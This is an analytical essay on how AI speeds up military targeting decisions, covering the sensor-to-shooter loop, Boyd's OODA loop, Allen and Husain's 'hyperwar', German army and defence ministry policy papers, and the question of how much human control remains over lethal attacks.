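# The speed of military AI decisions: the sensor-to-shooter loop, hyperwar and combat at machine speed

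## The steps from sensor to weapon and the time each takes

The sensor-to-shooter loop, which soldiers also call the kill chain, is the series of steps from detecting a target, through identifying it and approving an attack, to striking it and checking the result. The sensor may be a drone's camera, a radar or a satellite. The shooter may be a howitzer, a rocket launcher or an armed drone. The time these steps take matters because many targets move. For example, a rocket launcher that drives off after firing leaves its opponents a few minutes to hit it.

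Armed forces were trying to shorten this chain long before the current interest in AI. The US Air Force settled on the steps "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" in the late 1990s under General John Jumper, according to an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, and NATO still uses them with one addition. Software can now search images and merge reports much faster than human staff can, and some theorists expect this to lead to hyperwar, combat in which decisions are automated and people play little part. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, describes a "fundamental tension" between the wish to use AI's speed and the need for human control within the decision cycle.

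Several German institutions work on the problem:

- The defence ministry sets policy for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces; the German Ministry of Defence also publishes a yearly report on defence research.
- The Amt für Heeresentwicklung, the army's concepts centre, works out how land forces should fight in future.
- The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) in Hamburg is a military think tank.
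- The two Bundeswehr universities, in Munich and Hamburg, educate officers and do research.
- The Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, some of it for the military.

### One strike from start to finish

Suppose an enemy howitzer stands at the edge of a wood, twenty kilometres from the nearest friendly gun, and a reconnaissance drone flies over it.

Before a howitzer can be targeted, somebody has to notice it. Without AI, an operator watches the video, or an analyst goes through satellite images one by one. Image-recognition software can mark the likely objects instead. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses algorithms that pick out missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in optical and radar satellite images. According to the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, everyone on the staff sees the detections in real time once the software has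 processed a satellite's pass. At this point the howitzer is only a candidate target. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the staff must still decide whether it deserves further attention.

The report then has to reach people who can act on it. In the traditional sequence, the observer reports up the chain of command, a headquarters processes and verifies the report, and other staff coordinate the guns. According to Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions*, the whole sequence, through to the strike, takes minutes to hours. Much of the remedy is ordinary networking without AI. The German manufacturer Hensoldt, for example, sells software called TARANIS ADLER that connects sensors and guns. AI helps when several sensors detect the same object. It can merge a radar track, a drone picture and an intercepted radio signal so that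 staff do not mistake one howitzer for three. All this depends on data that the software can read. In 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied ammunition supply and air sortie planning and found that access to data was the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software. Much of the data the programs needed was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

Identification is harder than detection because the staff must confirm that the object is a howitzer, that it belongs to the enemy and that it is not a dummy. In NATO's "fix" step, specialists also measure its position precisely enough for a weapon that steers to coordinates, make an initial risk assessment, and work out how long the chance to attack will last. The "track" step then continues in the background. Sensors keep following the howitzer so that the identification remains valid, and they record how civilians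 move around it.

AI can propose a classification within moments, but errors at this step matter a great deal. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm did worse when the weather changed and had to go back to the developers. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI* (2026), a study of what AI could do for the Bundeswehr, Frank Werner of GIDS describes a well-known experiment in which a little added image noise led a program to classify a panda as a gibbon, and he worries that a school bus could be classified as a tank.

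NATO's doctrine puts approval and the choice of weapon in one step, confusingly called "target". The staff check the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians and make sure the attack will not interfere with other friendly operations. They also match a weapon to the effect they want. Final approval comes with the order to the chosen weapon. Software can list which launchers are in range and have suitable ammunition, and it can send the request to the right staff. The Kentucky National Guard describes a roughly similar process in an American artillery brigade. Software filters the data, people validate the result against the commander's objective, and the confirmed target can then pass into the fire-control system that generates the fire mission.

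The weapon then has to reach the target. A shell covers twenty kilometres in roughly a minute, while a propeller-driven munition at 120 kilometres an hour takes ten minutes to fly the same distance. A loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it hits a target, may already be overhead. AI can do little to shorten the flight time, though it can guide a weapon through the last stretch when jamming has cut the radio link. Finally, somebody checks the damage so that the staff can decide whether to attack again, which is why "loop" is a better word than "chain".

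An American exercise shows most of this sequence in practice. In summer 2020, at a US Army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's news brief *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The corps later refined the software, the Maven Smart System, in regular exercises. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. But this compares staffing in exercises with staffing in a war, and it doesn't include times for the separate steps.

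German trials also aim to shorten the time from sensor to weapon. Army Recognition's *Germany Accelerates Sensor-to-Shooter Links With LUNA NG Drone in Bundeswehr Trials* reports that in January 2026 the Bundeswehr tested a drone that fed target data into a network of unmanned systems. Another trial that year used shared software to connect a reconnaissance drone to loitering munitions. Defence Blog describes a reduction from minutes to seconds but gives no measured times, so the figure is best read as a goal.

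NATO also allows commanders to work in a different order: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Most of the thinking then comes before any target is detected, when the staff settle which types of target matter, where to look for them and how certain an identification has to be. After a detection, they compare what they see with these standards. A person's judgement therefore need not come between the detection and the shot, which is easy to overlook in arguments about removing people from the loop.

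### Boyd's loop

Writers on military AI usually explain the value of speed with another loop, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat decisions as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, recounts that Boyd first developed the idea to explain air combat in the Korean War. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, grasps what the turn means, chooses a response and moves the stick. By then the enemy has done something new. A pilot who repeatedly completes the cycle sooner leaves the other reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd called this operating inside the adversary's loop.

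In *Organic Design for Command and Control*, Boyd (1987) describes orientation, the second step, as the picture of the world that a person brings to events, shaped by heritage, culture, experience and the unfolding situation. He calls it the most important part of the loop because it governs what people notice, what they decide and how they act. For example, two officers can watch the same drone video and one may see a retreat while the other sees a trap.

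That briefing begins with Boyd's complaint that the institutional response to a run of failed exercises and operations had been more sensors, more computers and more display devices, all tied into one giant system. He wanted commanders and subordinates to share so much experience that they could act together with few explicit messages, which would make them faster. Speed without such harmony, he warned, led to confusion and eventually chaos. He still wanted to shorten the time his own side took and lengthen the time the enemy took, but slowing the enemy does not require a faster computer.

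Many later users of Boyd's OODA loop kept its four steps (observe, orient, decide, act) but lost his emphasis on orientation. Early versions looked like a simple circle, but according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, an essay on a website devoted to Boyd's ideas, the sketch he produced in June 1995 put orientation at the centre. *Speed versus Quickness*, from the same website, describes an invented contest between a side with a faster loop and a side that understands its opponent better. The side with the better orientation holds the initiative, at least for as long as it can press that advantage.

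The sensor-to-shooter loop is a procedure for attacking one target, and it can be timed. The OODA loop describes how a person or an organisation copes with an opponent who adapts, and it may end in a retreat, a change of plan or a decision to hold fire. A force can complete the first loop quickly and still fail at the orientation step of the second, for example by destroying twenty dummy howitzers that it took for real ones.

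The most useful German account of where AI fits into Boyd's cycle is Metis' *Künstliche Intelligenz in Streitkräften* (2024), from the strategy institute of the Bundeswehr University in Munich. It takes an infantry operation by the Bundeswehr's rapid forces division as its example:

- **Observe.** AI merges what drones, radios, helmet cameras, service smartphones and satellites deliver into one picture for the commander.
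- **Orient.** AI turns the images into three-dimensional models of buildings and streets. Soldiers ask aloud for a covered approach or a landing zone. The software also classifies reconnaissance results and ranks them for targeting.
- **Decide.** The commander decides. AI lays out courses of action, plays them through in simulations and compares them with the orders and the risks, which may correct for a commander's pet ideas.
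- **Act.** AI helps to write the order, draw it on a map and break it down for the units below. Units that need terrain data can get it directly, without a request to headquarters.

The "act" step in this scenario ends in a written order, not an explosion. Metis also notes that acting need not involve an explosion, giving the example of a German trial drone that could fly wounded soldiers out. It presents the scenario as an ideal case, and in April 2024 it judged that much military AI, in Germany and abroad, was still theoretical or in early trials. That judgment is now dated, as CSET reports that by 2026 American combatant commands around the world were using systems such as Maven.

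Metis gives two reasons for keeping the decision with people: machines could not yet handle the ill-defined, data-poor problems of combat, and they cannot understand or bear the legal and moral consequences. Improvements in software will weaken the first reason but not the second.

### Proposing a target and attacking one

A decision-support system is software that merges data and proposes targets or plans, which a person then accepts or rejects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand. Machine learning now derives many of those rules from data. The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, and so is Uranos KI, which the Bundeswehr is introducing first with its armoured brigade in Lithuania. According to Werner, a later version of Uranos KI is meant to connect to weapons as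 well, so that an attack can begin as soon as possible after a target is identified and selected. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave the standard description of the division of labour in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET. He said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI cuts processes that take hours or days to seconds.

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. This capability is old. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar missiles and anti-ship missiles that can pick one vessel out of a group, within limits their operators set beforehand. They also describe drone equipment from Ukrainian firms that takes over only when jamming breaks the link to the pilot, so the drone is remote-controlled for most of its flight and close to autonomous at the end.

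Decision support can also be dangerous. Wood and colleagues argue that it raises a problem that autonomous weapons mostly avoid, because it lets people hand over the choice of whom to attack while formally keeping it. They think the main worries with autonomous weapons are reliability and predictability, at least when the autonomy covers only the final stage. Metis compares the bad case of decision support to a minotaur, which has a human body and a bull's head. The machine directs, and the person approves its proposals every few seconds or minutes out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough checking.

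Writers usually distinguish three degrees of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Werner's example is a drone that searches by itself but cannot fire without a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can stop it, as in some air defence. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves attacks or supervises the system after it is activated. Other scales exist, including a British one with ten levels. The three terms describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself, since the same air-defence battery can run in more than one mode. Werner, who writes in a personal capacity, expects supervision to become the more common arrangement because forces can adapt it to stricter rules of engagement.

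The degree of human control affects how long an attack takes. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the person can intervene only between the machine's announcement and its shot, and if that interval is two seconds, the right to intervene is of little use. With a person out of the loop, there is no wait for human approval. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) finds wide agreement that people should stay in the kill chain but a wide range of views on what they should do there. German policy, for example, calls for human control but does not require a person to act in every attack.

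### Adding up the minutes

If the steps follow one another, the length of the loop is the sum of their times:

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{identify}} + t_{\text{approve}} + t_{\text{weapon}} + t_{\text{flight}} + t_{\text{check}}$$

The following example uses invented numbers for illustration. "Analysis" covers everything up to a confirmed identification, and "approval" includes the choice of weapon. The example omits the damage check.

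| Step | Without AI | Share | With AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 12 min | 60% | 0.5 min | 6% |
| Approval | 5 min | 25% | 5 min | 59% |
| Flight | 3 min | 15% | 3 min | 35% |
| Total | 20 min | | 8.5 min | |

Analysis is now 24 times faster, but the whole loop is only about 2.4 times faster, a pattern computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The officer who approves the attack takes as long as before, and that approval now accounts for most of the delay. Further work on the software can save at most another half-minute, while halving the approval time would save two and a half minutes. Wood and colleagues expect the same problem in air combat, where commanders may come to see the human as a "temporal bottleneck".

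The number of targets adds to the pressure. With the same invented times, one analysis cell that spends 12 minutes on each target passes on five an hour, and one approving officer could clear twelve. If the cell spends half a minute on each, it can pass on 120 an hour, provided there are that many to find. The force then needs ten officers, or one who spends thirty seconds on each case. Probasco writes that American army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour on which targets to choose and which to dismiss. At that rate, if all twenty members of a cell like the one in the exercises did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target.

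Adding up the times for each step can misstate the total. If a legal adviser checks the target while the gun crew loads, only the longer of the two times counts, and a wrong identification sends everyone back to the start. Steps other than approval can also be shortened. In the example, a loitering munition already overhead might cut the flight time from three minutes to half a minute and the whole loop to six minutes, but the five minutes of approval would then make up 83% of the loop. To shorten it much further, a commander has to give the approver less time for each target, move approval before detection, or do without approval.

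## Why speed is said to decide battles

Commanders accept a greater risk of mistakes when they give the approving officer less time or approve attacks before anyone has detected a target. Advocates of these changes believe that slowness is the bigger risk, because a launcher that gets away can fire again from somewhere else. Some advocates also expect people to make very few of the decisions in a future battle.

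### Allen and Husain's hyperwar

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, and Amir Husain, the founder and chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition, gave this expectation its best-known name, hyperwar. Their 2017 article "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, defines it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. In hyperwar, people give broad instructions, and machines plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of individual decisions without further human input.

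According to the author notes, Allen sat on SparkCognition's board, so both men had a commercial interest in armed forces buying more AI. This is a reason to read them carefully, but German army planners, who did not sell software, made a similar case two years later.

Allen and Husain point out that the word "hyperwar" was already used in the Second World War, for a war that spanned the globe and many theatres at once. American air-power theorists gave it another meaning after the 1991 Gulf War. Colonel John Warden, one of the main planners of the air campaign against Iraq, pictures an enemy state in *Air Theory for the Twenty-first Century* as five rings, with the leadership in the middle and the armed forces on the outside. Aircraft would strike the important points in all the rings at almost the same time, so that the state would go into shock before it could repair anything. Colonel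 Richard Szafranski, who answered Warden in the same book, noticed that the planning could not keep up. Staff took so long to write the order assigning aircraft to targets that the enemy had changed by the time it took effect. In Allen and Husain's hyperwar, machines do that planning too.

The two men illustrate their idea with a pair of invented attacks on American destroyers. In one, an unnoticed cyberattack corrupts the ship's sensors and locks the crew out of its defensive weapons. Then a swarm of autonomous weapons arrives in waves. The sailors have seconds or less for each decision and cannot keep up. Within minutes the ship is burning and listing, and the wounded captain orders the crew to abandon it.

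The other attack takes place in May 2027. This time AI defeats the cyberattack within microseconds, infers in less than a second that something worse may follow, and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that his weapons are ready and releases the ship's "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of his hand. Autonomous aircraft then fight one another. Three blasts hit the ship and kill several of the crew, but the ship survives. The captain later realises that people put the ship at risk at nearly every point where they had to act.

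The story is not a fair comparison of fast and slow decisions. The crew that loses its ship is slow, but it also has blinded sensors, locked weapons and no antiswarm batteries, so a much faster crew might well have lost the ship too. Allen and Husain also leave the release of the weapons to the captain, even though their story is about the limits of human reactions.

Allen and Husain's argument, which is stronger than their stories, begins with the limits of human attention. People can make only so many careful decisions before they need rest, and when they tire they fall back on instinct. Allen and Husain cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who ruled less carefully when their blood sugar was low, a finding that other researchers have since disputed. Software does not tire, and a force can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes, so the supply of decisions would be practically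 unlimited.

They also argue that fast coordination lets a small force beat a large one. An attacker does not have to be stronger everywhere, only at one place and for long enough to win there before help arrives:

$$t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{gather}} + t_{\text{fight}} < t_{\text{reinforce}}$$

In an invented example, a defender has 100 vehicles spread evenly over ten positions, and an attacker has 30 drones. The attacker is outnumbered by more than three to one, but if all the drones converge on one position, they outnumber its ten vehicles by three to one. If the neighbouring positions need 15 minutes to send help, an attacker who takes ten minutes to decide has five left to gather the drones and fight, while one whose software decides in a second has nearly all 15. The attacker can then disperse the drones and repeat the attack at the next position.

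The defender also spends part of its reinforcement time making a decision. If it automates that decision, help arrives sooner and much of the attacker's advantage disappears. Under this argument, whichever side is currently faster has an edge, and the other side has a strong reason to catch up.

Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, describes how a program might choose where to attack. It would divide the battlefield into a grid and calculate the ratio of the two sides' strength in each cell over a given span of time. A hypersonic missile can affect many more cells in a short time than a tank, which can affect only a few. The program would then look for the plan that did the most damage with the least movement and the fewest losses, and it could improve by playing against itself millions of times. No human staff could follow thousands of these ratios as they changed. Husain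 concludes that a small, mobile force under AI control could "always" outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional one at the critical points, and that an enemy with a much slower OODA loop could not respond.

"Always" is too strong, because the calculation depends on knowing what is in each cell, and a program that counts decoys as tanks will get the ratios wrong however quickly it works. Husain reviews how good AI has become at perception, decisions and action, but he doesn't separately discuss orientation, which Boyd considered the most important step in his loop.

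Allen and Husain also want autonomous weapons for reasons that have little to do with speed. Robots need energy and ammunition but no food or medical evacuation. A force can train one machine and copy what it has learned to all the others. A drone that makes its own decisions can also keep working when the enemy jams its radio link.

Husain was more cautious about people's role in an interview published by C4ISRNET in 2017. He said hyperwar would shrink the OODA cycle "to nothingness" and make it almost impossible to keep people in the loop in most places. But he expected that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts, and he thought people should decide whether to start a war. He warned that reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety and transparency, but that keeping too much would leave a force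 vulnerable to an enemy with a faster loop.

### The German army's version

The German Army Concepts and Capabilities Development Centre (Amt für Heeresentwicklung) issued a position paper on AI in July 2019 and an English edition, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Land Forces*, that November. The paper grew out of workshops with the Fraunhofer Society that identified more than thirty possible uses of AI in land forces.

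It is an army study, and the centre states at the outset that it does not reflect the position of the defence ministry (BMVg) or bind the chief of defence in his planning. The ministry set out its policy in a separate AI concept, which it put into force on 9 April 2026. The army paper is still valuable because its planners explain in unusual detail why they think an army cannot do without AI.

They open with a story of their own, in which a Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs and her battalion are protecting a transformer station. Cyber specialists have been fending off hackers for days, and now enemy drones are attacking. The battalion shoots them down with lasers and other air-defence weapons, but the fighting ties down more and more of its troops. Brigade headquarters sends a company from a drone battalion to help. The company has four platoons with 5,000 small drones each, ranging from smaller than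 a tennis ball to more than a metre across.

One platoon hides its vehicles in two abandoned industrial buildings and opens the hatches. Within minutes, all 5,000 drones have taken off and formed swarms. Several hundred with cameras spread out over more than two kilometres. Others jam enemy drones, intercept them or relay messages, and some carry very small munitions. Software classifies the enemy vehicles, works out how they are organised and keeps updating an estimate of what the enemy intends.

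Fuchs then decides to lay out some of the armed drones as a barrier, as an earlier commander might have laid a minefield. When enemy vehicles drive into it, several hundred drones rise within seconds. They destroy the vehicles' sensors and mark the vehicles so that other weapons can attack them at any time. Fuchs has chosen to create the barrier, but no one in the story picks the individual vehicles that the drones attack.

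A drone battalion like the one in the story later appeared in the Amt für Heeresentwicklung's *Entwicklung und Einsatz Automatisierter Systeme* (2020), a set of briefing slides. The slides include it among a division's troops in ideas for the army's structure after 2032.

The centre adopts the term hyperwar, which it says NATO was discussing at the time, but uses it slightly differently. Allen and Husain define hyperwar by the near-absence of human decisions, while the German planners mean ordinary combat combined with waves of cyberattacks and large swarms of automated and autonomous systems. They think this changes the pace of combat but not its basic structure, because a force will be able to act faster and over wider areas and will therefore have to.

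Decisions that can take hours in the army's planning process will have to take minutes or even seconds. The centre calls this "fighting at machine speed", a phrase it takes from the military literature. It also expects forces to "deploy at machine speed", for example by using rockets to deliver drones.

Command posts would also have to change. Once drones and other sensors cover the whole battlefield, a headquarters that stays in one place is easy to find, and it is a valuable target. The centre therefore believes that static command posts have no future and that headquarters will have to keep moving and, where possible, have a backup.

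Commanders will also often be out of contact. The planners expect cyberattacks and jamming to disrupt communications in nearly every critical phase, with only short periods in which messages get through. They describe information as a third "expendable", alongside ammunition and fuel, that will almost always be scarce when it matters most. Commanders near the fighting must then make the decisions, often in only a few seconds. A headquarters in the rear can still direct the battle through an extended form of mission command, the German tradition of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

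One argument for moving decisions closer to the front is that events will move too fast for a distant headquarters. A separate argument is that the headquarters will lack information or be unable to pass on its orders. Jamming would move decisions to the front even at today's pace of battle, and it is as much a reason to give junior officers more freedom as it is to give machines more.

### Release windows

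The paper's most far-reaching claim is that in a hyperwar, software will decide within fractions of a second which combination of weapons attacks which targets. The centre believes that no person can assign weapons to targets in the most intense phases of such a fight, and that AI must also control the defence because the enemy will attack at the same pace.

With ten incoming drones and ten interceptors, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to give each interceptor a different target. With twenty of each, there are about 2.4 billion billion. No officer can compare more than a tiny fraction of these in the seconds available, but a computer can find the best match almost instantly, using methods that predate modern AI. Machine learning is more useful for the earlier step of recognising what the incoming objects are.

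Commanders still have to release the weapons, but they "will no longer select individual targets". They will instead approve the use of weapons for a particular area and period, called the release window. The German text, from the German army (Deutsches Heer), puts slightly more weight on the commander's role, because in it the commander releases the *Wirkung*, the effect on the enemy, while the English edition refers to releasing systems for use.

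With a release window, a human gives approval before a target is detected, so approval no longer adds to the time between sensor and weapon. The planners can therefore ask for reactions in seconds and still count on a human decision.

How much the commander has decided depends on the size of the window. An approval for two kilometres by two for ten minutes covers a small area that the commander may be able to watch throughout. An approval for ten kilometres by ten for two hours covers 25 times the area for 12 times as long, so there are 300 times as many square-kilometre minutes in which a bus or an ambulance might turn up. The commander can give either approval with one order. The centre sets no maximum area or time, and it does not say what should happen if civilians enter the area after the release.

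The paper's list of proposed projects also includes an AI fire-control program for artillery battles that would select targets and choose ammunition and weapons. It would also estimate where the enemy was looking and direct attacks on the enemy's reconnaissance troops. The project's stated aim was to find out whether such a program was feasible and effective.

The planners have more modest ideas for large headquarters, where they want AI to condense reports, point out risks in a plan and suggest courses of action, supporting the existing staff without taking over their roles. They would therefore delegate the most to machines at the front, where time is shortest and mistakes kill people most directly.

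### Six reasons for using AI

The centre lists six "driving forces" behind its proposals, which it says "can neither be influenced nor avoided":

- Potential enemies are acquiring AI. If the German army has none, it will have gaps in its capabilities that they can exploit.
- Combat is becoming more dynamic. Weapons reach further, sensors cover more ground and direct engagements are shorter, so commanders must act faster.
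- Qualified people are hard to recruit, and the shortage may get worse. Automation could simplify complex tasks for those who remain.
- Money buys less, and other resources such as radio frequencies are limited. AI might achieve a greater effect for the same cost, for example with many cheap drones.
- Sensors deliver more information than staff can process in the time they have.
- Civilian companies are improving computers and AI quickly, and arms makers that supply potential enemies are building on their work.

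Only the points about dynamic combat and the flood of information directly concern the speed of decisions. Shortages of people and money would be reasons to automate even in a slow war, and they apply to maintenance and personnel management at least as much as to combat. The planners say that AI works best where training data is plentiful, and they give personnel and equipment management as examples.

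Rapid civilian progress makes another kind of speed important, namely how quickly an army replaces its equipment. The centre estimates that a new generation of computer hardware or AI can often double a system's effectiveness and that a new generation arrives every two or three years. If every generation did so, a force that took *T* years to buy a system, while its rivals upgraded every *g* years, would fall behind by a factor of

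$$2^{T/g}$$

With a ten-year procurement, that gap is a factor of about 10 if generations last three years and 32 if they last two. The real gap would be smaller, because doubling the quality of an image-recognition program does not double the number of shells or the range of a gun. But the calculation shows why the planners worry about procurement almost as much as about battle. They recommend regularly upgraded modular equipment and a new national defence agency to speed up development.

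The claim that nobody can influence these forces is harder to accept. It holds for an army planning centre, which has to prepare for whatever weapons its opponents may build, but less so for governments, which can negotiate limits on weapons, even if they often fail. German recruitment and defence spending also depend on government decisions.

### From information to effect

The six forces explain why the army wants AI. According to the centre, AI would help it win through a chain in which information superiority leads to command superiority, which leads to superiority of effect. In the simplest case, an artillery duel, both sides have guns of equal range. One side's drones find the enemy's guns first, which is information superiority. Its headquarters understands the reports and issues a fire order while the enemy staff is still sorting through theirs, which is command superiority. Its shells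 land before the enemy guns fire or move, which is superiority of effect.

The final goal is older than the AI paper. In *Rüstung digitalisierter Landstreitkräfte* (2018), a paper about equipping digital land forces, the German army (Deutsches Heer) wrote that it must regain superiority of effect and then keep it. The word "regain" implies that the army thought it had lost that superiority.

More sensors produce more data, and the centre believes that headquarters without AI will not be "remotely able" to evaluate it, however well trained their staff. Such a headquarters may have excellent sensors and still decide late. The planners regard AI as essential mainly because they think an army needs it to turn what it knows into timely orders, and needs timely orders to use its weapons before the enemy does. If they are right, an army without AI can lose to an enemy with similar guns and sensors.

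The centre's paper contains a weaker and a stronger version of this argument. The weaker version, in the discussion of headquarters, is that better information can become better command and finally greater effect "only thus", through much faster and more effective staff work with AI. This makes AI necessary, but it may not be enough. The stronger version, in the list of goals, is that information superiority "will lead to" command superiority and so to superiority of effect. This does not follow from the weaker version, because a headquarters may issue the right order in ten seconds to a battery that has run out of shells. The planners acknowledge this when they write that successful command depends on having enough of the right resources in the right place at the right time.

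The planners offer little evidence that the chain holds in battle. They cite no exercises, simulations or past campaigns, and their main example is games. AI was already far better than people at chess, Go and poker, and the centre expects it to outperform human commanders wherever a military decision can be reduced to a game with clear rules. That is a reasonable inference, and the planners sensibly add that the simplification must not remove any option that matters for winning. But chess players can see every piece and poker players know which cards are in the deck, while a commander may not know how many units the enemy has and must also keep civilians out of the line of fire. The centre itself calls for research into which parts of command can be reduced to such games, and it wants trials before any purchase because AI's effectiveness is often unpredictable.

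### Authority over life and death

The army planners also write that people must always keep authority over life-and-death decisions. They endorse "effective human control", which covers a weapon's critical functions and its whole life cycle. They regard lethal autonomous weapons as undesirable for military as well as political and legal reasons. However, they expect potential enemies to build them and want Germany to develop defences.

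These statements are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In one paragraph the centre writes that people "will retain responsibility and make decisions themselves". A few lines later it writes that AI must "replace the functions of individuals in processes entirely", because the army can't otherwise reach the speed it needs. Any necessary supervision would then be remote.

One way to reconcile them is to say that the commander exercises authority over life and death by opening the release window, knowing that people may die and deciding that the attack is justified. This is convincing for a barrier of drones on an empty road with enemy tanks approaching. It is less convincing when the window covers a large area for several hours, because the commander then decides on a kind of target and cannot know who will be there.

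The planners' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon also removes much of the conflict. It covers only weapons that are meant primarily for lethal force against people alone and that assess situations, decide and learn without any human intervention. Weapons intended mainly for use against tanks, aircraft or ships don't qualify, so a swarm that destroyed tanks by itself would fall outside the definition, even though there are people in the tanks. The centre's definition of autonomous weapons in general is narrow too, since it covers only systems that are unpredictable because they learn or make new rules. The centre classes the German air-defence gun Mantis as merely automated. Under the broader definition common in the international debate, which does not require a weapon to learn, the drone barrier would probably count as autonomous.

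The definition also exempts any weapon whose operator can override it or call off its mission at any time. But if, as the planners forecast, jamming almost always disrupts communications at critical moments, operators will often be unable to reach their drones when they want to stop them. Even with a perfect connection, they may have too little time to step in.

Frank Sauer, a political scientist who works on autonomous weapons, mentions the centre's papers in a chapter for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. He considers their treatment of the subject partly outdated and overtaken by the scientific and diplomatic debate. This makes the paper a weaker guide to what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the case for speed does not depend on those definitions. Other German officers have continued to make that case.

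### Later German, American and Chinese arguments

Torben Arnold, a lieutenant colonel, wrote *Neue Technologien für die Bundeswehr* (2024) as a visiting researcher at a Berlin think tank. He argues that AI, unmanned systems and loitering munitions make combat faster and deadlier and leave fewer places to hide. He believes German forces will not be able to hold their own unless they adopt all three quickly and widely, and he wants about ten percent of the defence budget to go to digitalisation, AI and other new technology. In his view, machines must do whatever they can, and people must do the rest.

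But Arnold leaves the choice between courses of action on the battlefield to a person. He wants drones that can continue with an earlier order when jamming cuts them off, and he likes loitering munitions partly because an operator can call off the attack until shortly before impact. He also reports that in 2024 the Bundeswehr was still far from exchanging information in real time. For such a force, better radios and usable data may save more time than an algorithm that picks targets.

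In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, Bock and Schmarsow, a flotilla admiral and a major, argue that new technology changes war so much that armed forces must adapt how they command. They expect AI to help people make faster and better decisions. But there can be a trade-off between speed and quality, because an officer can use the minutes saved on analysis either to check the target or to attack sooner.

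The word hyperwar is also still in use. In *Hyperwar and the dehumanisation of war*, Bussmann (2026), of the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg, examines it from an ethical standpoint.

American and Chinese officials use other terms. In its 2023 strategy for adopting data and AI, the US Defense Department called its aim "decision advantage" and named five elements of it. One is a fast, precise and resilient kill chain. The others include understanding the battlefield and keeping forces supplied, so the term covers the quality of decisions as well as their speed. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving towards "informationised" forms, which rely on networks and data, and that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Chinese military writers call this next stage "intelligentised" warfare and expect AI to become as central to it as networks were to informationised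 warfare. In his C4ISRNET interview, Husain argued for American haste by pointing to Beijing's plan to become the dominant AI power by 2030 and warning that dominance in AI would bring dominance on the battlefield.

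## The German defence ministry's position

The defence ministry (BMVg) agrees with the army's planners that the Bundeswehr has to decide faster, and it has tried to set out what people must still do as decisions speed up. Its main policy statement is *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), officially concept K-9000/102, which applies to everything the ministry runs, from personnel offices to weapons. The public version largely follows a classified one, so the Bundeswehr may have further rules that are not public.

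Before the ministry published the concept, Frank Sauer complained in his Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung chapter that Germany had no official document on autonomous weapons comparable to those of its partner countries. He thought this made it harder to agree on standards with allies and weakened Germany's influence in international talks.

The ministry wants its staff to enable responsible use of AI without greatly restricting or delaying it, and it treats bans as a last resort. It has to write many of the rules for military AI itself, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

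### Why the ministry wants more speed

The ministry expects AI to "optimise" the chain from sensor to weapon. It believes that combat will become faster and more precise as a result, cover more ground and take more varied forms. It gives no times or error rates. "Precise" could refer to hitting the aiming point or to choosing the right target, and a munition may strike within a metre of its aiming point and still destroy the wrong vehicle.

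The concept's goal, like that of the army's 2019 paper, is superiority in information, command and effect. To achieve this, the ministry adds the idea of deliberately overloading the enemy's command. It refers to "mosaic warfare", in which many small, specialised units combine as needed, instead of a few large platforms.

If an enemy headquarters can deal with 12 problems an hour, and German drones, jammers and rocket launchers together cause 20, the backlog grows by eight an hour. After three hours, 24 problems are waiting, and a new one has to wait two hours for an answer. No single German action has to be especially quick, as long as there are enough of them at once. But the enemy can use AI too, and a headquarters that can handle 25 problems an hour will have no backlog.

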